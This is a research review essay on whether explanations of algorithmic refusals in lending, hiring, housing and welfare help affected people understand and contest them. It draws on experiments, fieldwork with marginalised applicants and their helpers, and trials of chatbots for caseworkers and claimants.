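Psychologists distinguish several kinds of perceived fairness. Procedural fairness is about how an organisation reached its decision, and informational fairness is about whether it told the person enough. Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’*, tested whether the form of an explanation affects such judgments. They wrote fictional cases in which a computer refused someone a loan or a promotion, denied them the cheapest car insurance or froze their bank account. In one online experiment, 325 people in Britain each read twelve cases. Some got no explanation, and each of the others saw one kind throughout: a list of factors marked with pluses and minuses, a counterfactual, a similar past case, or statistics on people of the same age, sex or income.

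The kind of explanation people saw made little difference. Going by the reported statistics, it accounted for about 3% of the variation in how fair they found the process in the loan cases, and it had no reliable effect on most other ratings. In a second experiment, 65 people read that four companies had turned down the same applicant, each with a different kind of explanation. The kind of explanation accounted for about 8% of the variation for loans, and explanations by example did worst. One participant in an earlier lab study had objected to explanations by example because one employee's poor performance didn't mean another would do badly.

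Bob would normally get one letter from one bank, so the first experiment is closer to his situation. It suggests that the bank's choice between these formats would hardly change how fair the refusal seems to him.

The amount of information may matter more. In a pilot study, Schoeffer, Machowski and Kuehl (2021) trained a model on home loan applications and showed some of its refusals to 58 people, about half of them students (*A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making*). One group saw only the applicant's details, a second also saw a ranking of factors, and a third saw both plus three counterfactuals. On a scale from 1 to 5, the three groups' average ratings were 2.79, 3.33 and 3.92 for informational fairness, and 2.92, 3.39 and 3.83 for trust. Procedural fairness rose less, from 3.28 to 3.91, and that difference was no longer clearly more than chance once the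 researchers allowed for variables such as participants' gender. They urged "utmost caution" because the sample was so small.

In their main study, *There Is Not Enough Information*, Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) then confirmed that the amount of information affects perceived informational fairness. People who thought they had been told enough also tended to trust the system more. Participants wanted explanations to be consistent, to make clear whether a higher value for a factor helps or hurts an applicant, and to recommend actions people can take.

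The pilot's model disagreed with the recorded decisions in about one in five cases. The researchers could have compared people's ratings of refusals that matched the records with their ratings of refusals that didn't, but they did not. We therefore can't tell whether extra information made anyone more critical of doubtful refusals or just happier with all refusals.

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) tested explanations separately from two other safeguards. They told 267 people that a bank had refused Kim a loan for a house or a holiday. Some participants saw the weight of each factor and a few counterfactuals, and others saw neither. They also varied whether a bank employee checked cases in which the system was unsure, and whether Kim could contest the refusal.

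Explanations had a large effect on informational fairness, with a partial eta squared of 0.22, meaning they accounted for about 22% of the variation that the other factors in the experiment didn't explain. The chance to contest the decision had a smaller effect on procedural fairness (0.14), and checks by an employee had no measurable effect on procedural fairness. How fair people found the process overall was much more closely related to procedural fairness than to informational fairness, so a bank that offers an explanation without an appeal may be improving the aspect that matters less to people.

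Even when Kim could appeal, people still felt that Kim had little say in the process. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated Kim's voice at −1.84 without an appeal and at −0.81 or −0.65 with one, depending on the type of appeal.

In a more worrying exploratory result, participants who said they knew little about AI rated informational fairness negatively without an explanation and much better with one. The effect was milder among people who knew more. If this holds outside the experiment, explanations most reassure the people least able to check them.

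### How readily people accept a refusal

Langer and Valera (2024), in *Leveraging Actionable Explanations to Improve People's Reactions to AI-based Decisions*, studied acceptance directly. They asked 138 people to imagine applying for a home loan at five banks, all of which turned them down. One rejection letter gave no reason. Two named a factor, such as insufficient monthly income. The other two were "actionable" and told applicants they would have a better chance with 10% more income or a 10% smaller loan.

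Participants rated each refusal on scales from 1 to 5. Giving any explanation raised perceived fairness by an average of 1.05 points and the attractiveness of the bank by 0.87. Actionable letters scored higher than letters that only named a factor, by 0.32 points for fairness and 0.38 for attractiveness, but by only 0.10 for procedural fairness. This supports the idea that people like to hear what they can do next. However, the actionable letters also contained more detail, which Langer and Valera acknowledge may be why they scored higher. Each participant also read all five letters, which may have enlarged the differences, as side-by-side comparisons did in Binns and colleagues' experiments.

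Participants thought the actionable letter that suggested a smaller loan would be easier to follow than the one that suggested earning more. Yet they found the bank that suggested the smaller loan less attractive, presumably because they had imagined needing the full amount. A bank that cared mainly about its image would therefore suggest earning more, even though applicants considered that advice harder to follow.

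None of the participants could have spotted a mistake, because the letters listed the applicant's age, tenure, income and bank balance as factors the bank had considered but gave no figures for them. *Beyond Explanation* calls this kind of problem "explanation without evidence", where somebody receives an explanation but can't verify or challenge it. If one of these banks had used the wrong income, participants would have read the same letter and had no reason to rate it differently.

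A bank benefits when applicants more readily accept a refusal, even a wrong one, but the applicants benefit only if the refusal was right. Suppose a bank refuses 100 people, 20 of them wrongly, and half of each group would ask for a review. If a more agreeable letter reduces this to a quarter, the bank gets 25 requests instead of 50, but only 5 of the 20 people it wrongly refused ask for a review, instead of 10. Langer and Valera measured ratings, not requests for review, so it remains open whether their letters would have this effect. They present explanations as a way to soften negative reactions and perhaps protect an organisation's image, which accurately describes what their experiment measured.

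### What job seekers choose when systems make mistakes

A recent experiment told participants how often a system gets things wrong. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, recruited 1,919 job seekers in the United States. Each made eight choices between two hiring systems, and the researchers randomly varied the features of both. The systems wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. This table shows how much each feature raised the chance that people chose a system:

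| Feature | Increase, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| AI makes suggestions and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens applicants and a human decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| 10% wrongful rejections instead of 30% | 28.5 |
| Human review after a rejection | 15.6 |
| Option to ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
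| Independent check for bias | 6.8 |

People value an explanation about as much as the option of a human assessor, and somewhat less than an appeal. The value of both explanations and appeals was practically the same at every error rate. If people wanted appeals only to correct mistakes, they should value them more when the system makes more mistakes. Wang and colleagues think people may value a fair procedure partly for its own sake, because it treats them with respect. They can't rule out other reasons, for example that people trust an appeal less when the system behind it seems bad.

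The first two rows of the table suggest that people don't always recognise what would protect them. If the AI screens applicants first, the human never sees those it rejects and so can't correct its mistaken rejections. Participants valued this arrangement almost as much as one in which the human sees every applicant, and the small difference didn't grow as wrongful rejections became more common. The short descriptions may not have made the distinction obvious, but real job advertisements and rejection letters are unlikely to make it clearer.

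Two differences in design may explain why Wang and colleagues' participants strongly preferred a human, while Yurrita and colleagues found that human checks made no difference. In Wang and colleagues' experiment the human made the decision, whereas in Yurrita and colleagues' loan scenario an employee looked only at uncertain cases. Wang and colleagues' participants also had to choose between systems, while participants in the loan experiment rated a single process.

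Appealing in this experiment cost nothing and took no time, whereas Universal Credit claimants spent months disputing their earnings. The job seekers also chose between descriptions and never received a rejection, so we don't know how many would have appealed, or whether they would have known what to challenge.

### Whether people understand the system

People can also be wrong about how well they understand an explanation, so some researchers have tested them with tasks. In *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2023) used the Austrian job predictor that the same group later studied in its interviews. They explained it to 30 people with a flowchart. Ten read additional text, ten heard a researcher talk them through the chart and could ask questions at any point, and ten clicked through an interactive version.

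Participants then estimated the chances of invented jobseekers, judged whether the system had treated them fairly, and explained in their own words how it would rate a new case. The researchers looked for six signs of understanding from a theory of learning, such as applying the information to a new situation or seeing it from someone else's point of view.

The format had only a limited effect. Participants who read the text struggled more, and those who had a conversation talked more and related the system more often to their own lives. But the groups also differed in other ways. For example, three people in the conversation group were looking for work, compared with none in the text group. Participants also couldn't look back at the explanation during the tasks, so the researchers were partly testing memory, whereas a claimant can keep a letter and reread it.

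Two car mechanics in their twenties illustrate why understanding matters for contesting a decision. One, who had read the text, said he didn't know how the formula worked but called a rating fair "because I was of the same opinion". The other, who had discussed the system with a researcher, argued that a jobseeker's rating was too low and that the human employee had been unfair as well. The first man's answer shows that someone can approve of a decision without being able to assess it, though two cases can't show that conversation made the difference.

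Experiments on interactive explanations have produced conflicting results. Cheng and colleagues found that interactive interfaces increased understanding, so Schmude and colleagues included an interactive version in their study. Bove and colleagues (2022) let people explore an explanation of an insurance price. People liked this, but it didn't measurably improve their understanding. Cheng's and Bove's teams used different tasks and interfaces, so Bove's result doesn't show that interaction is useless. A benefits office would have to test its own version.

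Factor rankings have done poorly in at least one large test. Bertrand and colleagues (2023) tested a simplified online life insurance adviser and found that explanations based on the customer's characteristics did not improve understanding compared with no explanation. More conversational versions increased people's trust in the advice, sometimes to their detriment. These customers could ignore the advice, unlike an applicant who has been refused, but the result shows that an explanation can raise trust without improving understanding.

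### Whether people recognise an unfair decision

Schoeffer and Kuehl (2021), in *Appropriate Fairness Perceptions?*, point out that research aimed at making people see a system as fair assumes that the system is fair. If it isn't, a good explanation should make people see it as less fair. To test this, researchers have to show participants fair and unfair systems and see whether an explanation helps them tell the difference.

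Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, studied how explanations affect judgments of fairness, using more than 160 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They used records from COMPAS, software that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. Some participants judged a model that was trained on the original data and predicted a higher risk if a defendant was Black. Others judged a model trained on data the researchers had altered to remove most of this bias. The study also included cases where changing only the defendant's race would have reversed the prediction. The researchers explained the predictions in the same four ways as Binns and colleagues, but generated the explanations from a real model.

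According to *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review of such research, counterfactuals and explanations by example were better at revealing that the model had treated some cases less fairly than others. Lists of factors and group statistics made people more confident that they understood the model, and so made it seem fairer.

A counterfactual helped because it could show directly that a different race would have changed the prediction. An explanation by example could show that few similar people's cases supported the prediction. Yet people rated explanations by example worst in Binns and colleagues' comparison. An organisation that chose explanations by such ratings might therefore drop one of the more revealing kinds.

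In another experiment described in the review, explanations lowered perceived fairness when they helped people see that an algorithm had distributed benefits unevenly, and raised it when they showed that the distribution was equal. So explanations don't always make people more accepting, at least when the explanation shows the unfairness.

Still, recognising racial bias in a stranger's case is different from finding a mistake in one's own. Participants in Dodge and colleagues' experiment also brought their own views on algorithms and on the use of race, which affected their judgments. Few of the other experiments varied the quality of the decisions at all:

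| Experiment | Participants | What researchers measured | Did they vary whether decisions were right or fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binns and colleagues | 19, 325 and 65 | Ratings of fairness | No |
| Schoeffer and colleagues, pilot | 58 | Ratings of fairness, trust and clarity | No |
| Yurrita and colleagues | 267 | Ratings of fairness | No |
| Langer and Valera | 138 | Ratings of fairness and of the bank | No |
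| Schmude and colleagues | 30 | Answers to tasks and interview questions | Not systematically |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,919 | Choices between systems | Yes, as a stated error rate |
| Dodge and colleagues | More than 160 | Ratings of fairness | Yes, for whole models and single cases |

None of these experiments measured whether people appealed against wrong decisions or whether their appeals succeeded. A more useful experiment would give participants a file about themselves, put a false entry in half of the files, and count how many people noticed it and asked for a correction. It would also have to count complaints about accurate files, because an explanation that makes everyone suspicious doesn't help people tell accurate files from inaccurate ones. It would need no new explanation software, and it could compare a factor ranking with a plain copy of the file.

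### Showing a system's bias to the person who decides

Explanations could also help decision subjects by making officials fairer. This would be particularly valuable for people who can't understand or contest a decision themselves. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, tested the idea with 48 non-expert Americans, half of them Black and half white. Participants decided whether to grant prisoners parole. They made 8 decisions on their own, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart. The chart showed how strongly the AI system was biased for or against an ethnic group, and which factors contributed to the bias.

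The researchers took criminal histories from the COMPAS records and paired each one equally often with Black and white candidates and with men and women. They also knew who had later reoffended, so they could count a decision as right if a participant denied parole to someone who reoffended or granted it to someone who didn't. They then calculated how much each participant's accuracy differed between groups:

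| | Alone | With AI recommendation | With recommendation and bias chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap by race, in percentage points | 26.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 |
| Average gap by sex, in percentage points | 24.5 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| Overall accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Usability score out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer but were less easy to use. However, the different numbers of decisions could produce the same pattern without any change in bias. The researchers measured the size of each person's gap regardless of which group it favoured, and luck alone produces large gaps when someone makes only a few decisions. For example, if a participant is right 60% of the time whatever the candidate's race, her expected gap is about 27 percentage points when she judges four Black and four white candidates, about 19 points with eight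 in each group, and about 14 with sixteen.

The observed gaps shrank in much the same way. Daish and colleagues say they ran a simulation beforehand and found no significant problem with the unequal numbers, but that is hard to reconcile with this calculation. Chance would also explain why the gender gap narrowed as much as the racial gap, even though the charts showed only ethnic bias.

The reported improvement in parole denials is also doubtful, for a similar reason. The share of denials that were correct rose from 45% when participants decided alone to 63% when they had the charts. But half of the candidates had reoffended, so if participants deciding alone were right 60% of the time overall, more than half of all their denials must have been correct. The 45% is an average of individual participants' rates, which are unreliable for anyone who denied parole only once or twice.

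The charts also contained no real information about the recommendations. To keep control of the experiment, the researchers generated the charts with random numbers and made the recommendations right only half the time, whatever the chart showed, so participants could not have used a chart to work out which recommendations to distrust. A better test would use a real model with a known bias, give everyone the same number of decisions in each condition, and recruit people who make such decisions for a living. A parole board member or caseworker may respond differently when told that a system she uses every day is biased.

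## Fieldwork with disadvantaged people and those who help them

The participants in most of these experiments had no personal stake in the decisions. Karusala and colleagues instead interviewed people who were trying to get land or housing from the state, the charity workers and lawyers who helped them, and the officials who decided their cases. Neither of the two places they studied used an algorithm for these decisions. The researchers chose housing because public authorities are developing algorithms for it, and they wanted to know how marginalized people already deal with a refusal.

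### Land deeds near Chennai and housing near Boston

The Indian interviews took place in July 2023 in a mostly rural area outside Chennai. The applicants were Irula, a tribal people whom India officially recognises as historically marginalised. They wanted a free land deed, which a family needs before it can build a house under a government scheme. Karusala held group interviews with 20 applicants, 18 of them women, in three villages. She also interviewed two coordinators and a lawyer who worked with a local charity, and six officials, one of them an elected village leader.

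The 15 American interviews took place in two cities near Boston. Six were with people who had applied for public housing or rent vouchers, or were at risk of losing them. The others were with two case managers who help such people with applications and appeals, three lawyers, and four employees of the housing authorities.

Near Chennai, applicants struggled to get any decision. They lost income when they travelled to government offices, and officials asked for bribes or claimed never to have received an application. The coordinators, who were Irula themselves, advised families to keep a dated copy of their application and had officials sign it at every follow-up visit. If an official still didn't respond, the coordinators could file a formal request for information or hand the application to the head of the district on a Monday, when the officials below him had to be present. The lawyer could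 also petition the state's high court.

When all this failed, the coordinators organised sit-ins. One concerned a woman whose husband had disappeared. She couldn't get a widow's card, which gives access to benefits, because she had no death certificate. The district head had repeatedly refused her and others in the same position, but he issued the cards after they came as a group and attracted media attention. These women would have learned from a counterfactual explanation that they needed to bring a death certificate, which they couldn't get.

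The American authorities were easier to deal with. They had a formal appeals process, and their refusal letters included information about legal services. But after years on a waiting list, applicants generally had only ten days to answer a letter, and the authorities removed people who didn't reply in time. One woman who had checked on her application regularly for about ten years found that her name was gone, and staff told her to reapply.

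The authority sent its letters by certified mail, which requires a signature, but staff wondered whether some people ever received them. One employee waited a few extra days before sending a refusal to an applicant whose address was a homeless shelter. If she had met an applicant and knew they didn't speak English, she added a Google Translate version of the letter. Both kindnesses depended on what she happened to know about the person.

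An explanation also needs to arrive while the person can still object. European data protection law gives an organisation a month to answer a request for an explanation, so someone with ten days to object could receive it too late, unless the organisation sends it with the decision or extends the deadline for objecting.

### A successful appeal without an explanation

One of the American applicants, a mother from El Salvador, had asked for priority on the waiting list. The housing authority refused, but she won on appeal. In her interview she talked mostly about being pushed out of her home and about her fear when she learned that other tenants had complained about her young son. When the researchers asked if she knew why the authority had refused her, she replied, "I still don't understand actually why we were denied."

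She would have failed the kind of comprehension test researchers use in experiments, but she got what she needed because her case manager understood the refusal and guided her through the appeal. The reasons for the refusal mattered, but they had to reach someone who could act on them. This is only one case, and we can't tell whether a clearer letter would have let her manage alone.

One woman was reluctant to appeal because, as an immigrant, she didn't want "to stir up trouble" and felt grateful to be allowed to live in the country. Even after winning, she said she wouldn't appeal again because she didn't want to bother anybody. A clearer letter would probably not have overcome this reluctance. One case manager said she first builds trust with such clients, then explains in everyday language what they could lose by not appealing. Sometimes she also asks a friend of the client to help explain.

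The Irula applicants had a more concrete fear. Residents of one village said a local leader had moved them down the list for government housing because they hadn't supported him in an election. Some women hesitated to see officials alone, saying that unlike educated people they couldn't "speak well or courageously". But they were willing to act together, and the coordinators sent joint letters from several families and went to meetings with them. Explanations usually go to one person at a time, which is a disadvantage here. Karusala and colleagues suggest that an algorithmic system could show applicants and their helpers, in anonymous form, who else it had turned down and why.

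Lawyers knew things that no explanation of the decision would have included. A tenant at risk of losing her home might apologise at the hearing and promise that it won't happen again, whereas a lawyer might point out that she is in treatment for anxiety and depression, and offer a new assessment and a talk with her doctor about her medication. American law requires housing authorities to make reasonable accommodations for disabled people, but tenants often don't know that their circumstances count. One lawyer said that agencies sometimes fail to help people who don't use the term "reasonable accommodation", although the law doesn't require people to use it.

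Karusala and colleagues therefore propose that explanations include common defences and background information that helps in an appeal. This seems one of the most useful ideas in the study, and it requires no access to the model. However, an authority has little reason to write a good list of arguments against itself, so it would be better for legal charities to write it.

### What the study can show about algorithms

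Karusala and colleagues conclude that information about a decision is necessary for contesting it but not sufficient. They have good evidence that it isn't sufficient, but it is less clear who needs the information, since the mother from El Salvador won without it and the women without death certificates won through public pressure.

How the researchers recruited participants may also have made helpers look more important than they are. They reached the Irula applicants through the charity, whose staff also translated from Tamil, and reached several of the American applicants through lawyers and case managers. People who had appealed successfully on their own were less likely to be in the sample.

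The absence of algorithms limits the findings in another way. The helpers succeeded by persuading, pressuring or embarrassing officials who could change their decisions. If a model had produced the refusals, the official across the desk might not have known the reasons or been allowed to overrule the model. Swedish caseworkers, for example, could rarely override a refusal of job support. On the other hand, a model's decision wouldn't depend on a bribe. The researchers acknowledge that introducing an algorithm could change how people behave and who has power over whom. Their findings on fear, language and short deadlines are the most likely to apply to automated decisions, because these problems arise after a decision, however it was made.

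One of the American lawyers did have experience with an algorithm. He was preparing a case against tenant-screening software that seemed to reject people without good reason, for example when they had vouchers. He worked with housing charities to find people the software had rejected, helped them with their refusals, and tested which kinds of application passed, in effect looking for counterfactuals from outside the system.

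### Counsellors and accusations of fraud

People especially need help when a system accuses them of fraud. In Michigan, the MiDAS system falsely accused tens of thousands of people who had claimed unemployment benefits. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) reports that reversing the policy took nine years and a $20 million settlement. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026) reports that wrongful accusations by such systems around the world have led to bankruptcy, job loss and psychological trauma.

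Schmude and colleagues worked with social counsellors in three stages to develop their interface for contesting the output of a system that detects welfare fraud:

1. They analysed what information counsellors need.
2. They worked out what the interface would have to do and how easy it would have to be to use.
3. They designed rough versions and then more finished ones, and evaluated both.

Counsellors in the study prioritised information about the procedure and tools for exploring the model's predictions interactively. They wanted explanations to be short and easy to understand. Explanations helped them find possible reasons to contest a decision and made it easier to talk to clients. Conversational explanations let them ask whatever they needed to know, but human intervention remained crucial.

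The counsellors also stressed that explanations must take account of the emotional effect on clients. Earlier research supports this concern. Schmude (2025), in *Explainability and Contestability for the Responsible Use of Public Sector AI*, writes that people who felt personally affected by the Austrian job predictor tended to make sense of it more through empathy and self-reflection than by explaining or applying its rules. A claimant who reads that a computer has flagged her as a likely fraudster may stop reading before she reaches the list of factors.

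A counsellor, unlike a letter, can read the explanation first and choose when and how to discuss it. But protecting people from upsetting information is risky. If the system flagged a claimant because of a bank account that isn't hers, she is the person most likely to notice the mistake, and a counsellor who leaves out the account to spare her feelings may withhold the fact she needs to contest the decision. The client should therefore be able to see everything the counsellor sees, even if they don't start with it.

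The needs of the participating counsellors shaped this interface, which they would use on behalf of decision subjects. Their priorities are good evidence of what helps in their work, but not of whether clients would win more appeals or would agree with the counsellors about what is too distressing.

The counsellors' wish to explore predictions fits Huang and Grote's proposal that caseworkers help people ask a model "what if" questions. They also say that model cards, short documents that usually describe a model's type and performance, could help people decide what to ask. They think an extended version could help people who want to contest a decision. A counsellor could use the same card for hundreds of clients, so it would take little work per person.

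### People with sight loss

Studies of particular disadvantaged groups are rare, and some involve people who would use a system at work rather than people it would make decisions about. Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?*, reviewed 79 studies from 2019 to 2024 that tested explanations with users. Three discussed accessibility, mainly for colour-blind people, and only one of those three included participants who reported a visual impairment. The most common explanation methods, SHAP and LIME, usually present their results as charts.

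The researchers then built a prototype that predicts road traffic and explains its predictions with both methods. Their imagined user was Caroline, a traffic manager who has been blind since birth and uses a screen reader, a program that reads text aloud. Six accessibility experts tried the prototype first and recommended a written description for every chart. Ten people with sight loss then signed up for an online session, but only three completed it. Two were completely blind and one had low vision.

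All three participants thought the simple explanations gave a better overall understanding than the detailed ones. They preferred paragraphs or short points to complex charts, and found tables hard to follow even when the screen reader announced the row headers. One said that the information in a detailed explanation was readable but its significance was often unclear to a blind person. That explanation listed "occupancy" (how full the road is) with an importance of 1,778.71.

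Many sighted people wouldn't know how to interpret that number either. The study had no sighted participants for comparison, so it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from blindness and how much from the method. Peixoto and colleagues call the results preliminary. Still, the session shows that an organisation can make every word of an explanation available to a screen reader without helping the listener understand.

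Caroline is also in a much stronger position than a benefit claimant. She knows the subject, works with the software daily and can ask her company's support team. A blind claimant might hear the explanation once, after a decision has gone against her. Like Caroline, the community health workers in rural India mentioned in Okolo and colleagues' review were users, since the tool was meant for them and not for their patients.

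### Borrowers and families under investigation

Ramesh and colleagues studied financially stressed people in India who borrow through loan apps, and who are therefore both decision subjects and users. Karusala and colleagues cite this study as part of research on vulnerable people subject to AI decisions about matters such as loans and jobs. They report that these people more often felt indebted and obliged, and saw the AI as an authority, than felt sceptical or unjustly treated. The borrowers' sense of obligation resembles the gratitude of the mother from El Salvador, although theirs concerned a private lender and hers a public authority.

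Someone who feels lucky to have received a loan on harsh terms won't demand the reasons for those terms, which is a problem for any explanation that people have to ask for. Ramesh and colleagues argue for helping people become more critically aware of automated decision systems and make sense of them together, in addition to technical measures.

Families under investigation by child-welfare services have even more at stake, because they may lose their children. Since August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a tool that scores families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls the county's hotline. The county held a competitive tender, commissioned an ethical review and had the tool evaluated. It considers this process a model of responsible AI governance.

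*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) reports that none of the official documents it examined shows the county receiving, considering or rejecting a challenge recorded in 2019 by researchers who worked with affected families. The county's 2024 evaluation measured the system's accuracy and whether it led to racial disparities, but could not address whether treating poverty as a sign of risk is itself harmful.

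An explanation of a single score wouldn't have helped with this objection. Suppose the county told a mother that her poverty had raised her score. The explanation might be accurate and clear, and she might have no error to report, but she would still object to the use of poverty. She needs a justification, and she needs someone who can change the system and is obliged to respond to her criticism. The 2019 researchers did ask decision subjects for their views, but that does little for those people if their answers don't reach the officials who design the system.

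### Explaining to the person or to a helper

Intermediaries may be the best people to give explanations to, since they know the rules and can use details that would overwhelm a client. A lawyer or adviser who learns how a system works can apply that knowledge to many cases. Advisers also notice when the same error affects several clients. As the housing appeal shows, a person can benefit from an explanation without understanding it herself.

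But many people have no helper. AdviceUK's *Trusted Advice When It Matters* (2026) reports that 51% of the member organisations that answered a survey had turned clients away in the past year for lack of capacity. AdviceUK, a network of advice organisations, has an interest in more funding for them. In its poll of the British public, 31% of those who had sought free, independent advice said that for at least one problem they had failed to get help, were still waiting or had waited over a month. An authority that explained its decisions only to advisers would leave these people without an explanation.

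Finding a helper is also hard. The coordinators near Chennai went door to door and recorded which documents each family had. Harvard CRCS's *Contestability on the Margins*, the research centre's summary of the housing study, reports that many applicants near Boston didn't know whom to call. The researchers suggest that a system ask applicants whether they would like an advocate to contact them. This is better than printing a phone number on a refusal, because people who are afraid or ashamed only have to say yes. But it only works if there are enough advocates to make the calls.

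People can become dependent on helpers. The mother from El Salvador had been through an entire appeal and was no more willing to try another. Helpers can also take over, deciding which facts matter and coaching clients to give short answers and avoid outbursts at hearings. One of the American lawyers described this as preparing clients for how lawyers and hearing officers think. It may well win cases, but a client could leave with her housing and still feel that nobody had heard her story. Karusala and colleagues use the idea of accompaniment partly in response to this danger. It requires helpers to learn from the people they support and to continue until those people, not the helpers, consider the task finished.

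Help can also protect a person's dignity, a benefit that researchers would miss if they counted only successful appeals. Another woman in the American study was losing her rent voucher and came to accept that she had no legal defence. She still wished an advocate had been with her at the hearing, because she would then have "at least left with my dignity and my self worth".

If an authority sends out poor explanations and charities spend their time deciphering them, the authority saves money at the charities' expense. Dedyaev judges whether a welfare system supports people or controls them mainly by who bears such burdens. In his account, a supportive system makes the state bear the burden of false accusations, while a controlling one shifts it to the claimant. On this view, an authority that relies on advisers to make its decisions understandable should help fund them, without choosing them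 or directing their work.

It makes sense to give the person and the helper different explanations of the same decision. The person needs the facts the authority used, the main reason, the deadline and the name of somebody who can help, all of which she can check or act on even without an adviser. The helper also needs the rules, the legal grounds for an appeal and some way to test the model, and should get them with the client's permission. The helper's explanation can be as technical as necessary because the client has a separate one.

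Some refusals could be avoided. Before refusing someone because of a criminal record, one of the housing authorities sends a letter inviting them to explain the circumstances. Few people reply, perhaps because the letters don't arrive. Karusala and colleagues suggest that an automated system could similarly prompt applicants for more information when their score is close to the threshold. This would help with borderline cases but not with large mistakes. It would not have helped Bob, because one false entry had put his score well below the threshold.

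### Chatbots for caseworkers

Some organisations have turned to chatbots because they have too few advisers. The most informative trial concerns SNAP, the American programme formerly known as food stamps. In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles charities, with an average of four years' experience. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules, such as whether a particular client could deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Specialists who audit SNAP cases had checked the answer key.

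The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work without a chatbot. The other 94 saw a suggested answer with every question, and the researchers had set in advance how many suggestions would be wrong.

| Accuracy of the suggestions | Number of caseworkers | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57.1% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73.2% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76.3% |

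Correct suggestions from the chatbot helped caseworkers, especially with hard questions. Caseworkers who saw only correct suggestions got 65% of those questions right, compared with 22% for those without a chatbot. But on easy questions, where caseworkers did well on their own, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds.

Gosciak and colleagues focused on caseworkers partly because trained people can stop wrong answers from reaching clients. The results only partly support this. Caseworkers accepted many wrong suggestions and rejected many right ones, so those with a good chatbot did worse than if they had copied its answers.

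This result doesn't show that claimants would do better with the chatbot alone, because each question came with the relevant facts about the client and a list of possible answers. A real claimant has to know which facts to mention, and finding them out is a large part of a caseworker's job. The comparison probably also exaggerates how much the chatbot adds, because the researchers asked everyone not to use Google or other tools, which caseworkers can normally use.

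A real chatbot from Nava, a company that builds software for public services, inspired the trial. It answered 85% of the study's questions correctly, and between 76% and 82% of those in the 45-question sets given to caseworkers. Nava also tested it in practice for 14 weeks with 61 caseworkers at six organisations. Chen, Esposito and colleagues report in *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers* that about 65% of those with access used it, sending an average of 14 questions each, and that use declined over time. The evidence on whether it made their work easier was inconclusive. Its answers were at a US tenth- to twelfth-grade reading level, above the recommended eighth grade, so caseworkers would still have to simplify them for many clients.

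These accuracy figures are for questions about who qualifies for a benefit and what counts as income. They don't measure how well a chatbot can explain a refusal or prepare an appeal, which is harder. Even a chatbot that gets every SNAP rule right can't determine why an office turned down a particular family without that family's file. It may instead give a plausible but wrong reason, and the family could then argue against the wrong point in its appeal.

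### Chatbots for the people themselves

For *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), researchers built a prototype SNAP chatbot and interviewed ten current or former applicants and recipients, each of whom had been rejected at least once. All had household incomes below $50,000. But they were recruited through an online forum, nine had a university degree, and on average they rated their digital skills at 4 out of 5. They were much better equipped to question a chatbot than many people who need SNAP.

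People already use general chatbots for such problems. The British charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, surveyed 3,287 people in the winter of 2025–26. According to JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, 1,428 of them had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of these (16.3%) had asked a chatbot for help. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI for advice* (2026) adds that many of the problems, such as housing and debt, largely fall outside publicly funded legal aid.

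New Law Journal's *JUSTICE research finds AI chatbot chaos* (2026) reports that the people who used chatbots were more likely to be young, male and employed, and more likely to seek further help from an advice charity. So chatbots were not simply replacing advisers, and they may be less likely to reach the people who need them most. According to the article, the researchers also worry that a friendly, validating tone can reinforce false beliefs. Someone who is afraid of bothering the authorities might need encouragement, but it could also lead her into an appeal she can't win.

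Most people in AdviceUK's poll remained cautious. If a chatbot contradicted an independent advice service, 47% would follow the advice service and 12% the chatbot. People who can't get an adviser don't have that choice, but simpler tools may already be enough for some tasks. The website Advicenow offers British claimants tools for writing letters that challenge benefit decisions, with examples of what other people have written. Its *Work Capability Assessment tribunal submission tool* is for people who dispute an official assessment of whether they are fit to work. The tools are meant for both claimants and those who support them.

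LSC's *A Texas legal services organization built three AI chatbots* describes a legal aid organisation's separate chatbots for staff and the public. One is for legal research, one answers employees' questions about forms and policies, and the third is for people looking for help. In *Solving the small frictions of legal aid referrals with light AI help*, the company Propel describes a more modest use of AI, identifying a suitable legal aid organisation for people with serious SNAP problems. A wrong referral can still delay urgent help by days, but it is easier to notice and correct than wrong legal advice.
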